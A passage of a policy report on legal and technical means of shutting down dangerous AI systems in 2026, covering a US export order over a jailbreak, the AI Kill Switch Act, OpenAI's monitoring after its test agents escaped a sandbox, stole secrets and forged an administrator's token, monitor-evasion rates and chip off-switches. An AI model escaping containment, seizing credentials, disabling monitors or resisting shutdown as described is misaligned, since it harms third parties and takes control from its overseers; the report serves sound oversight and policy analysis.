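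The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed AI should not take major military action on its own, as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither article reports a separate session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel, so it is unclear whether either existed by the end of the month. The two countries were also arguing over technology. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

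A working channel would let one government warn the other quickly, but the other would still have to decide whether to believe the warning. If American officials had asked in mid-July whether a Chinese model was attacking Hugging Face, they could not have told from the reply alone whether a "no" was true. A state that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to blame an escaped AI system. The two governments would therefore need to agree on what evidence should come with a message, such as samples of the attacker's code or records from the servers involved. They could also agree that a government reporting an escaped system must isolate the data centre it came from before asking the other side to close anything.

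## Legal powers to order a shutdown

Private companies own most of the computers that frontier models run on, so a government that wants to stop a model usually has to order a company to do it. The United States has no law written for that purpose, but in June 2026 it forced two of the most powerful models offline, apparently under an export law.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. *The Wrong Lever*, from adakonig's personal newsletter, says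 the company had ninety minutes to comply. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* gives no figure, but reports that Anthropic said it could comply in time only by cutting off all its customers.

Fable 5 had been public for three days. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes it as a version of Mythos with added safeguards. The order followed a warning that someone had got around those safeguards. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who took his concerns to the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

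The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these before the release, and that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had them too.

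The stated concern was that people would misuse the models, and neither side claimed that a model was acting on its own, so the order is a poor precedent for stopping a rogue system. It restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. If a model had been resisting its developer, such an order would have shut out customers and some researchers while the model kept running. Rozenshtein argues that a ban on foreign staff may also exclude people the company needs to fix the flaw.

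The company cooperated with the order and cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users in a few hours, which is fast enough for all but the shortest response windows.

### Why the order was controversial

The government never published its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers under a 2018 law. They control technology as well as physical goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

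The argument is strongest for a model's weights, which are plainly technology. But customers of Fable 5 never received the weights. They only sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such use. The government could argue instead that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only as a precaution, assuming Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

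Rozenshtein's main criticism is that the decision followed no standard, so nobody could say in advance what a company had to do to avoid such an order or get it lifted. He calls the order a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested facts and personal conflicts, though he found its legal basis plausible and doesn't claim that the jailbreak was harmless. Transformer points out that the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models ten days before the order.

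Challenging the order in court would also have been difficult. The 2018 law, if that was the order's basis, exempts export decisions from the usual procedure for suing a federal agency, although a company can still claim that a decision violates the Constitution. The legal technology firm Legion LegalTech did sue, and members of both parties in Congress asked for the order's legal basis. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the order at the end of June but said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". The models had been offline for 18 days.

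The government also used a gentler method that month when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, Lau and colleagues report. Such a request needs no legal basis, and OpenAI had good reason to agree because a competitor had just lost its two best products. But a request works only while the company wants to stay on good terms with the government.

### Powers in Europe, China and Britain

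Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

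Article 93 is product-safety law, much better suited to a model that turns out to be dangerous after release than to one that has escaped. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which could easily take longer than an escaped system needs to spread. The Commission can keep a model away from European customers, but Article 93 gives it no clear way to make an American company stop running that model in an American data centre.

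China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, let regulators order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. In 2025 China also added AI security risks to its national emergency response plan. Such a plan can specify which agencies respond and who coordinates them, but it is not the same as published criteria for when officials would halt a model.

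Britain has no statute for ordering an AI shutdown, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has identified gaps in the country's powers to handle an AI emergency. The closest substitute is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations expire after 30 days, and much sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. These limits are a good model for other countries. But ministers would have to write the regulations during the emergency, and the regulations would have little effect on a model running abroad.

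A weakness of both the European and Chinese powers is that they mostly apply to models that a company offers to customers. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased research model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

If an American company refused to stop a rogue AI system today, officials would probably have to go to court. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut off the electricity instead. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the Department of Homeland Security direct power to order a shutdown.

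The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would also cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year.

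A company must be able to stop the model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department must also consider requiring milder options for responding to credible evidence that an incident may be coming. For example, a company might slow the model, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

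**What triggers an order.** The secretary of homeland security must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by a system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
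- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

Three of the bill's triggers require no harm, although news reports have concentrated on the ones that involve deaths and damage. These three make the bill much more useful in an emergency, because officials could act on a disabled shutdown script before anyone dies, but they also make the power very broad.

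The measures in the order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident, and can go as far as a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks compliance through audits, technical data or inspections. The secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order.

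Preserving the weights is sensible. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong, and a company is less likely to resist an order that doesn't destroy its most valuable property. But the company then has to guard a file that could be used to restart the system.

**How a company can object.** A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and not answering counts as a refusal. The company can also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, and an order has no expiry date.

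The bill's maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. For a company that only just qualifies, with $500 million a year in revenue, each $20 million fine is nearly 15 days' revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, it is less than four hours' revenue. A large developer might prefer to pay if it thought a shutdown would lose it the lead over its competitors. For a stronger remedy, the secretary can refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue for "appropriate relief". A judge could then order the company to comply and hold its managers in contempt if they refused, but that takes time.

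### Would the bill have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

The bill might not have applied, because the attack took place during a test. Anadolu Agency reads the bill as generally excluding such incidents. The bill could also be read the opposite way, since it defines red-teaming (testing in which people try to provoke failures) as taking place in a "controlled environment", and agents loose on another company's servers are hardly in one. However, the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that ExploitGym fell into that category.

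It is also unclear whether OpenAI would count as a covered company, because the definition refers to a system offered to others. OpenAI sold access to some of its models, but not to the research model mainly responsible. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions, or Congress could do so in the bill. The testing exemption would need a separate amendment, such as a rule that the exemption ends as soon as a system reaches computers outside the test.

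Without these changes, the bill would be weakest during internal testing. Tests need some exemption because researchers have to be able to provoke deception in a laboratory without triggering a federal emergency, but that reason doesn't apply once a third party's servers are under attack.

### California's proposal and the other federal bills

In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required an AI kill switch. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require one, CalMatters reports. His order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the November report whose reporting and auditing proposals would tighten SB 53. It also proposes letting officials halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News.

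An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters describes the power as a backstop for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models.

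The table compares the two detailed American proposals with the June order and the EU's power.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Court review | Duration | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order of June 2026 | No published standard; the stated reason was a jailbreak | Commerce Department | Limited, if based on the 2018 export law | No published limit; lasted 18 days | Withdrawn; the department may reconsider |
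| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | EU courts | No fixed limit | In force; enforceable since 2 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Secretary of homeland security | Federal appeals court; the order stays in force meanwhile | No limit | Introduced in July; not law |
| California's report | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | State officials | Yes, with a possible temporary injunction | Until the immediate danger has passed | Recommendation; needs legislation |

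Unlike the federal bill, California's trigger allows officials to act before an incident has happened. If a developer discovered that its model was likely to escape during an upcoming training run, Californian officials could order the company to cancel the run. The secretary of homeland security could do so only if the model had already done something on the federal bill's list.

California would set a higher standard, "compelling evidence." That is reasonable for shutting down a service that millions of people use, but too strict for minor, reversible steps. The law could instead let officials pause one training run on reasonable suspicion and require compelling evidence only for a complete shutdown.

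Two other proposals in Congress include emergency powers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with support from both parties, on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. An online analysis of the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, explains that its emergency authority applies only to "catastrophic risk". The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are much higher than the AI Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths or $100 million, but the authority covers the risk of such harm, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. One listed source of that risk is a model that evades its developer's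 control.

The other proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined on 19 November. It would create a targeted power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. One of the three, Sara Jacobs, said states could adopt stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act came out of a package whose first draft would have overridden, for at least three years, state laws on how companies build models. An updated version would set a federal minimum, the Bureau of AI reports. The change matters for California because the first draft could have blocked a state shutdown power before anyone used it.

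None of these proposals is close to becoming federal law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and perhaps a December vote on a combined bill. Bills that have not passed by early January lapse when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. California may move sooner. CalMatters reports that its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

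### Are the triggers too vague?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), the legal scholars Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that it is "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. The Bureau of AI makes a similar complaint about the terms "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger". An official would have to judge whether they applied, under pressure and with whatever evidence was available.

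The secretary probably could not have used the AI Kill Switch Act to shut down Fable 5 at the time of the June order, because the bill exempts testing and the evidence was a demonstration by a business partner. If a customer had used the same jailbreak to plan a real cyberattack, the secretary would have had an argument. The bill defines loss of control to include a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, and a jailbroken model that helps someone plan an attack is arguably doing that. A bill about rogue AI could therefore also give the secretary power over ordinary misuse.

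The best way to make a vague shutdown trigger precise is to name behaviour that investigators can observe, such as a system disabling its shutdown mechanism. Such a trigger can be met on the first day. The usual remedy is a numerical threshold, such as 10 deaths, which is easy to check in court but is met too late, and a capable system could stay below it. The first trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act already names observable behaviour. The main problem is the catch-all about unintended goals at the end of the Act's list. Congress could let that trigger authorise only mild and temporary measures, or require one of the observable signs as well.

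Legal powers to order a shutdown will remain somewhat vague, because nobody can list in advance everything a misaligned system might do. This vagueness does much less harm if each order expires quickly and a judge reviews it promptly.

### Could a government abuse the power?

The June order gave critics a concrete reason for this fear. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order online as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, and Sacks gave a security reason for it. But the Stimson Center notes that officials can use export controls and model reviews both for safety and to discipline companies they consider disobedient. Just Security reports that Adam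 Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the order a significant step towards politicising AI and centralising control over it.

A shutdown power could also influence companies even if no one uses it. A developer that knows the secretary can switch off its main product may hesitate to criticise the government or refuse a military contract. Foreign governments worry about the power too. Some allies had been using Mythos to look for security flaws in critical systems and lost access overnight because of a dispute in Washington.

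The best reply is that the government already has such a power, but without the safeguards. For this reason, Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Dario Amodei had asked for much the same in an essay two days before the letter arrived. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model that independent testing shows to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A statute that listed the conditions for using the power would have required the Commerce Department to say which one applied.

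I find that reply only half convincing as an argument for the AI Kill Switch Act as drafted.

Under the bill, the secretary who issues an order also hears the first appeal, and the order remains in force while a court considers the second. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Had the bill applied, the secretary could have taken seven of those days to reject the company's first appeal, and the government could have lifted the order before any judge ruled on it. An abusive order could therefore do most of its damage without a court ever overturning it. The bill also leaves export controls unchanged, so an administration that didn't want to meet the bill's triggers could send another letter from the Commerce Department instead.

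Congress could fix much of this by making an order expire after, say, seven days unless a court extends it. Officials could still act at once in an emergency, and they would have a week to collect evidence. Courts can examine secret evidence in private, so secrecy is not a good reason to leave them out.

### Would a legal minimum make companies careless?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer also fears that such a law would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies only meet the government's requirements when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion.

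A legal minimum is most useful where the market doesn't reward anything better, even though companies sometimes treat the minimum as a target. Customers rarely choose a chatbot because its developer can shut it down quickly, so developers have little commercial reason to compete on shutdown speed. Competition had not led OpenAI to develop a fast shutdown by July 2026, when the company took ten days to find and stop every version of the models involved. The AI Kill Switch Act also doesn't require anyone to get approval before releasing a model, so it is less burdensome than the years of paperwork that Reason blames for holding back American commercial drones.

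Thierer's worry is more persuasive about shutdown capabilities that exist only on paper. A company could write a shutdown procedure, satisfy the department and never test it. California's proposal that developers demonstrate a shutdown directly addresses this, and the federal bill would be better with a similar requirement.

A government order would probably be slower than a shutdown by a developer that notices the problem and acts on its own. An order is useful mainly when the developer refuses to stop, or when its managers are still arguing about whether to.

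The draft bill is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. Reason also reports a concern that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but these dates don't support it.

### Could attackers seize the switch?

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states the most alarming objection in its title. If hospitals, banks and air traffic controllers depend on a few AI models, anyone who can switch those models off can do enormous harm. A hostile state could break into the shutdown system, or a rogue AI could use it against the defensive models that were about to catch it.

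The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this danger by not creating a central switch. According to Anadolu Agency, the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers and would instead send an order for the company's staff to carry out. An attacker would have to break into each company separately. Much of that risk exists today, because companies can already turn off their own models.

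Forgery is a more realistic danger. An urgent order that takes effect before any appeal is tempting to fake, especially for an AI system that can imitate an official's voice. Companies and the department could agree in advance how to authenticate orders, for instance with cryptographic signatures and a call back to a known number. The bill leaves these details to later rules. Its option of moving dependent services to a backup would also limit the harm from a false order, if the backup works.

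A legal order to shut down an AI doesn't help if its operators are locked out of the machine. The Washington Examiner describes a scenario in which a rogue AI attacks air traffic control and the power grid, and changes the passwords on its own servers so that its operators can't get in. Colgan and colleagues make a similar criticism of current proposals, which in their view settle who should decide to stop a system but give too little detail on how to do it. An order may also be no help when a model's weights are already public, since there may be no company to receive it.

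## Shutting down models, data centres and chips

A company that decides or is ordered to stop a model has to shut it down in many places. The developer loads copies of the same weights onto many chips, spreads them over several data centres so that one fault doesn't interrupt the service, and often rents those data centres from other companies. An agent's model may run on the developer's servers while the program that carries out its actions runs on a customer's computer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes companies building layers of defence rather than a single off switch.

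Responders can start with the narrowest step and move to a broader one if it fails.

| Step | Who can take it | Time needed after the decision | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent | The developer, or the customer who runs the agent | Seconds to minutes | That agent's task |
| Revoke its credentials | Whoever issued them | Minutes, if they know which ones | Other programs using the same credentials |
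| Disable a capability | The developer | Hours | Legitimate uses, such as security research |
| Withdraw the model | The developer | Hours for customers, days for every internal version | Every product built on the model |
| Shut down a data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Every other customer in the building |
| Stop renewing chip licences | Whoever holds the signing keys | Up to several days | Everything that runs on those chips |

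The times for withdrawing a model come from Anthropic's experience in June 2026 and OpenAI's in July. The other times are rough estimates, and the last row describes a proposal.

### From one agent to a whole building

OpenAI can stop an agent that a customer is running by refusing to continue its conversation with the model. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, a monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. The agent may therefore have deleted a database before the monitor flags the problem, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the deletion. The customer's software must also send out no further actions and not retry automatically. For some types of request OpenAI sends only a warning, and it doesn't apply this monitoring to its Chat Completions interface.

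Another monitor, which OpenAI described in July, pauses the session and lets the user decide whether to continue. This handles false alarms sensibly, but it is a weak safeguard when the user badly wants the task finished.

Revoking an agent's passwords and digital keys limits what it can do even if it keeps running. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials of one agent or of a whole company account. MuleSoft claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, Axios reports. But revoking the credentials an agent was given may not be enough, because in July's attack OpenAI's agents used credentials that nobody had given them. On 9 July they got access tokens valid for a year from OpenAI's package server. Four days later they stole the key that the server used to sign its tokens and forged an administrator's token. Cancelling every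 token that OpenAI had issued would not have cancelled the forged one, so responders would have had to replace the signing key.

A developer can also disable a capability by taking away a tool, such as internet access, or by blocking a class of requests. Fairly light restrictions can make a big difference. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that running the company's models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But these agents were trying to get a passing score, and a system determined to escape might ignore its instructions. The Fable 5 jailbreak also showed that people can get around filters.

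The last resort at this level is to cut power to the whole data centre. An electricity company cannot do this quickly by itself, because large data centres typically have batteries that take over at once and diesel generators that can run for many hours. The operator's staff have to shut those down as well. A cloud company would normally prefer to shut down only one customer's servers. It needs to cut the power only if it no longer trusts the software that controls the servers, for instance because an agent has taken over the machines running that software.

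### OpenAI's procedure since July

OpenAI has rewritten its rules for stopping its own agents. It is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to all work in which they can use tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects its teams to either rule out the alert or pause the activity within 30 minutes of the page.

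On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03. This procedure could have stopped the test by 13:03, before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43 or took over a machine outside their sandbox at 15:59. But staff who followed the rule at 12:33 might not have known what to pause, because the alert was about unusual requests linked to internal accounts, and OpenAI connected it with ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which would help with this problem.

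OpenAI's stated goal is also to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would need no human decision. It is working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that the company told members of Congress about this work after they asked about its safeguards in August. Tests are a good place to start because a false alarm delays researchers a little and cuts off no customers.

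An automatic stop works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. Axios reports that, by Anthropic's own account, 20 of 40 simulated attacks escaped its monitoring in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. An agent could also attack the monitor. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An agent trying to avoid shutdown could have used those credentials to stop the tool from detecting its activity. The equipment that stops agents should therefore run on computers that agents cannot reach from their network.

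OpenAI's planned protocol also assigns responsibility for approving a restart. OpenAI's restart of its cyber tests on 7 July showed that this approval matters nearly as much as the stop itself.

### Falling back on an older model

Managers will hesitate to withdraw a model if hospitals and banks have nothing to replace it with. With a "safe fallback", the provider keeps an older or weaker model ready and moves services to it if the main model becomes dangerous.

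Suppose a hospital group uses an AI model to watch its network for intruders, and the developer discovers that copies of the model are plotting to escape. The developer sends the hospitals' requests to the previous model, using instructions it has already tested with that model. The hospitals put extra security staff on duty because the older model will miss more intruders. When investigators find and repair the fault, the developer switches back.

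Having a fallback makes it reasonable to withdraw a model on weaker evidence. If withdrawing the model cost as much and worked as well as closing the cloud regions in the earlier example, the threshold for acting would again be 2%. A fallback that cut the cost from $10 billion to $2 billion would lower the threshold to 0.4%.

An older model brought back as a replacement may have the same fault. In July, OpenAI had to stop the main model and others derived from it, and a jailbreak that works on one release may well work on the one before. Going back several generations is safer but loses more performance, and customers may by then have designed their work around abilities that the old model lacks. Running the old model also requires chips. A provider that withdraws a model can run the old one on the freed chips, but a provider that has lost a data centre needs spare capacity elsewhere.

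Customers can prepare their own fallback, like the open-weights model Hugging Face used for its investigation. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that controls run by somebody else will fail at a time the user doesn't choose.

### Chips that need a licence to run

All the steps so far work only if responders know where the servers are and whoever controls them cooperates. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes building a security module into every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would let the chip work only if it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS mainly wanted to make smuggled chips useless, but a government could refuse renewals for any other reason, including to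 stop a rogue AI.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a tougher version. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple but necessary operation, such as addition. Each block has an allowance of zero when the chip is turned on. The block generates a long random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs the number with a secret key. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its circuitry and, if the signature is genuine, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops working when its allowance reaches zero. An old signature cannot be reused because the random number is different each time.

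A chip with what engineers call a dead man's switch stops working unless its authorization is regularly renewed from outside. Nobody has to send a stop signal, which matters if the chips are in a shielded building at an unknown address. A rogue system that cut its chips off from the outside world would only make them stop sooner, because they could no longer receive renewals.

The switch is slow, though. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate users. In the toy model, if the average response window is one day and the authority stops renewing three-day licences at a random moment in their term, the chips stop in time in about 32% of cases. With 12-hour licences, they stop in time in 79%. Both figures assume that detecting the threat and deciding to act take no time. The allowance also counts operations rather than hours, so a chip working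 at half speed can run for twice as long on the same licence.

### What exists already, and how the licence could fail

Much of the technology is already in use. iPhones contain hardware that blocks unauthorised apps, and Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised. CNAS says that some businesses also use hardware licences. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop features that could. Data centres would then need years more to replace their old chips.

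Petrie proposes to defend against physical attacks by putting many blocks on each chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100 chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie does not report tests on a manufactured chip, and a saboteur at the factory could still build in a way around the blocks.

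The signing key is an easier target than the chips. Anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie would keep several backups, require several independent parties to approve the key's use, and give each batch of chips a different key. However, his calculations assume a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or about 23,000 licences a second. People could not review each one, so computers would have to sign them, and a rogue system could attack those computers. The chips must also send out their random numbers, which is difficult in a data centre that its owner has sealed off from all networks.

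The legitimate holder of the key could misuse it. A government might shut down an ally's data centres during a trade dispute, much as allied users of Mythos lost access in June. Requiring approval from several countries would reduce that danger but slow emergency decisions. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) acknowledges that hardware controls can be desirable or undesirable, and cites Apple's Secure Enclave as a good one because it protects the owner's security and privacy. It is much harder to convince a customer that an off-switch held by a foreign government does the same.

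### What Congress is likely to require

The United States may soon have a chip-security law, but probably one that doesn't require an off-switch. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

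The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This requirement could be narrow. A version that Representative Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States or chips not meant for AI data centres. Regular inspections by auditors could satisfy the requirement without any change to the chip. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the chip measures had changed little.

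Earlier drafts of the Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to assess whether chips also needed a kill switch or a way to check what they were computing, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* explains. Nvidia objected to the whole idea with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *The Chip Security Act*, now cite the exclusion as proof that Nvidia has nothing to fear. Nvidia itself has announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips must use software that can track where the chips are.

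A register of advanced chips would help in an emergency even if officials couldn't stop the chips remotely. They could use it to find which buildings hold, say, 10,000 chips and phone the people who run them.

### MIRI's off switch for the world

MIRI wants to go much further with a plan it calls "Off Switch and Halt". Governments would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI systems and projects anywhere, and would then probably use those means to halt frontier development for a long time. A disaster that governments recognised as a warning might trigger a short pause, in one country or internationally, but governments could also act without waiting for a disaster. During the pause they would negotiate a lasting moratorium, which could still permit narrow AI for uses such as medicine.

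This would require states to agree on which activities to ban, how to verify compliance and how to respond to violations. They would also have to monitor advanced chips and restrict their use. MIRI also suggests restricting the publication of research that would let people build superintelligence with far less computing power, and steering key researchers towards safer work. Democracies would find the limits on publication especially hard to accept.

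MIRI argues that countries can build the switch before they agree on whether to use it, because it seems uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. That is a good reason to prepare, but MIRI underestimates the political obstacles. A country that opens its data centres to inspectors gives rivals information about its military and its economy, and it may reasonably fear that they will use the switch against it. MIRI replies that an international system carries less risk of war and authoritarian control than one country's race for dominance. It also warns that delay makes chip monitoring harder, since monitoring is promising mainly because so few companies can make the chips.

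The events of 2026 suggest that a warning may not be enough to create the political will for an international halt. OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and governments responded with investigations, bills, a voluntary accord and a diplomatic channel, but did not agree to a halt.

An off switch for AI development would also be only partly useful in an emergency. Training a frontier model takes weeks on a huge cluster of chips, which inspectors can find. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run, so an escaped copy could survive a halt to every large training run in the world.

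### Open weights, stolen weights and ordinary computers

A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers label them "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. The number of users is probably much lower, since one person can download a file many times, and the count doesn't show how capable the models are. But open models trail the best closed models by only months, and OpenAI expects them to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

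Hugging Face could delete a dangerous model's file, which would slow its spread but leave existing copies running. The largest open models need dozens of specialised chips, so many of the most dangerous copies would run in data centres, where an operator can turn them off. Services can also revoke the credentials that a copy uses.

Stolen weights present a similar problem, whether a thief took them or the model copied itself. The developer can shut down its own copies, and should if the model arranged the escape, but the stolen copy keeps running. If it runs on rented servers, the cloud company can shut it down once somebody identifies the account. If the servers belong to a criminal group or a hostile state, licensed chips might be the only remaining way to stop it.

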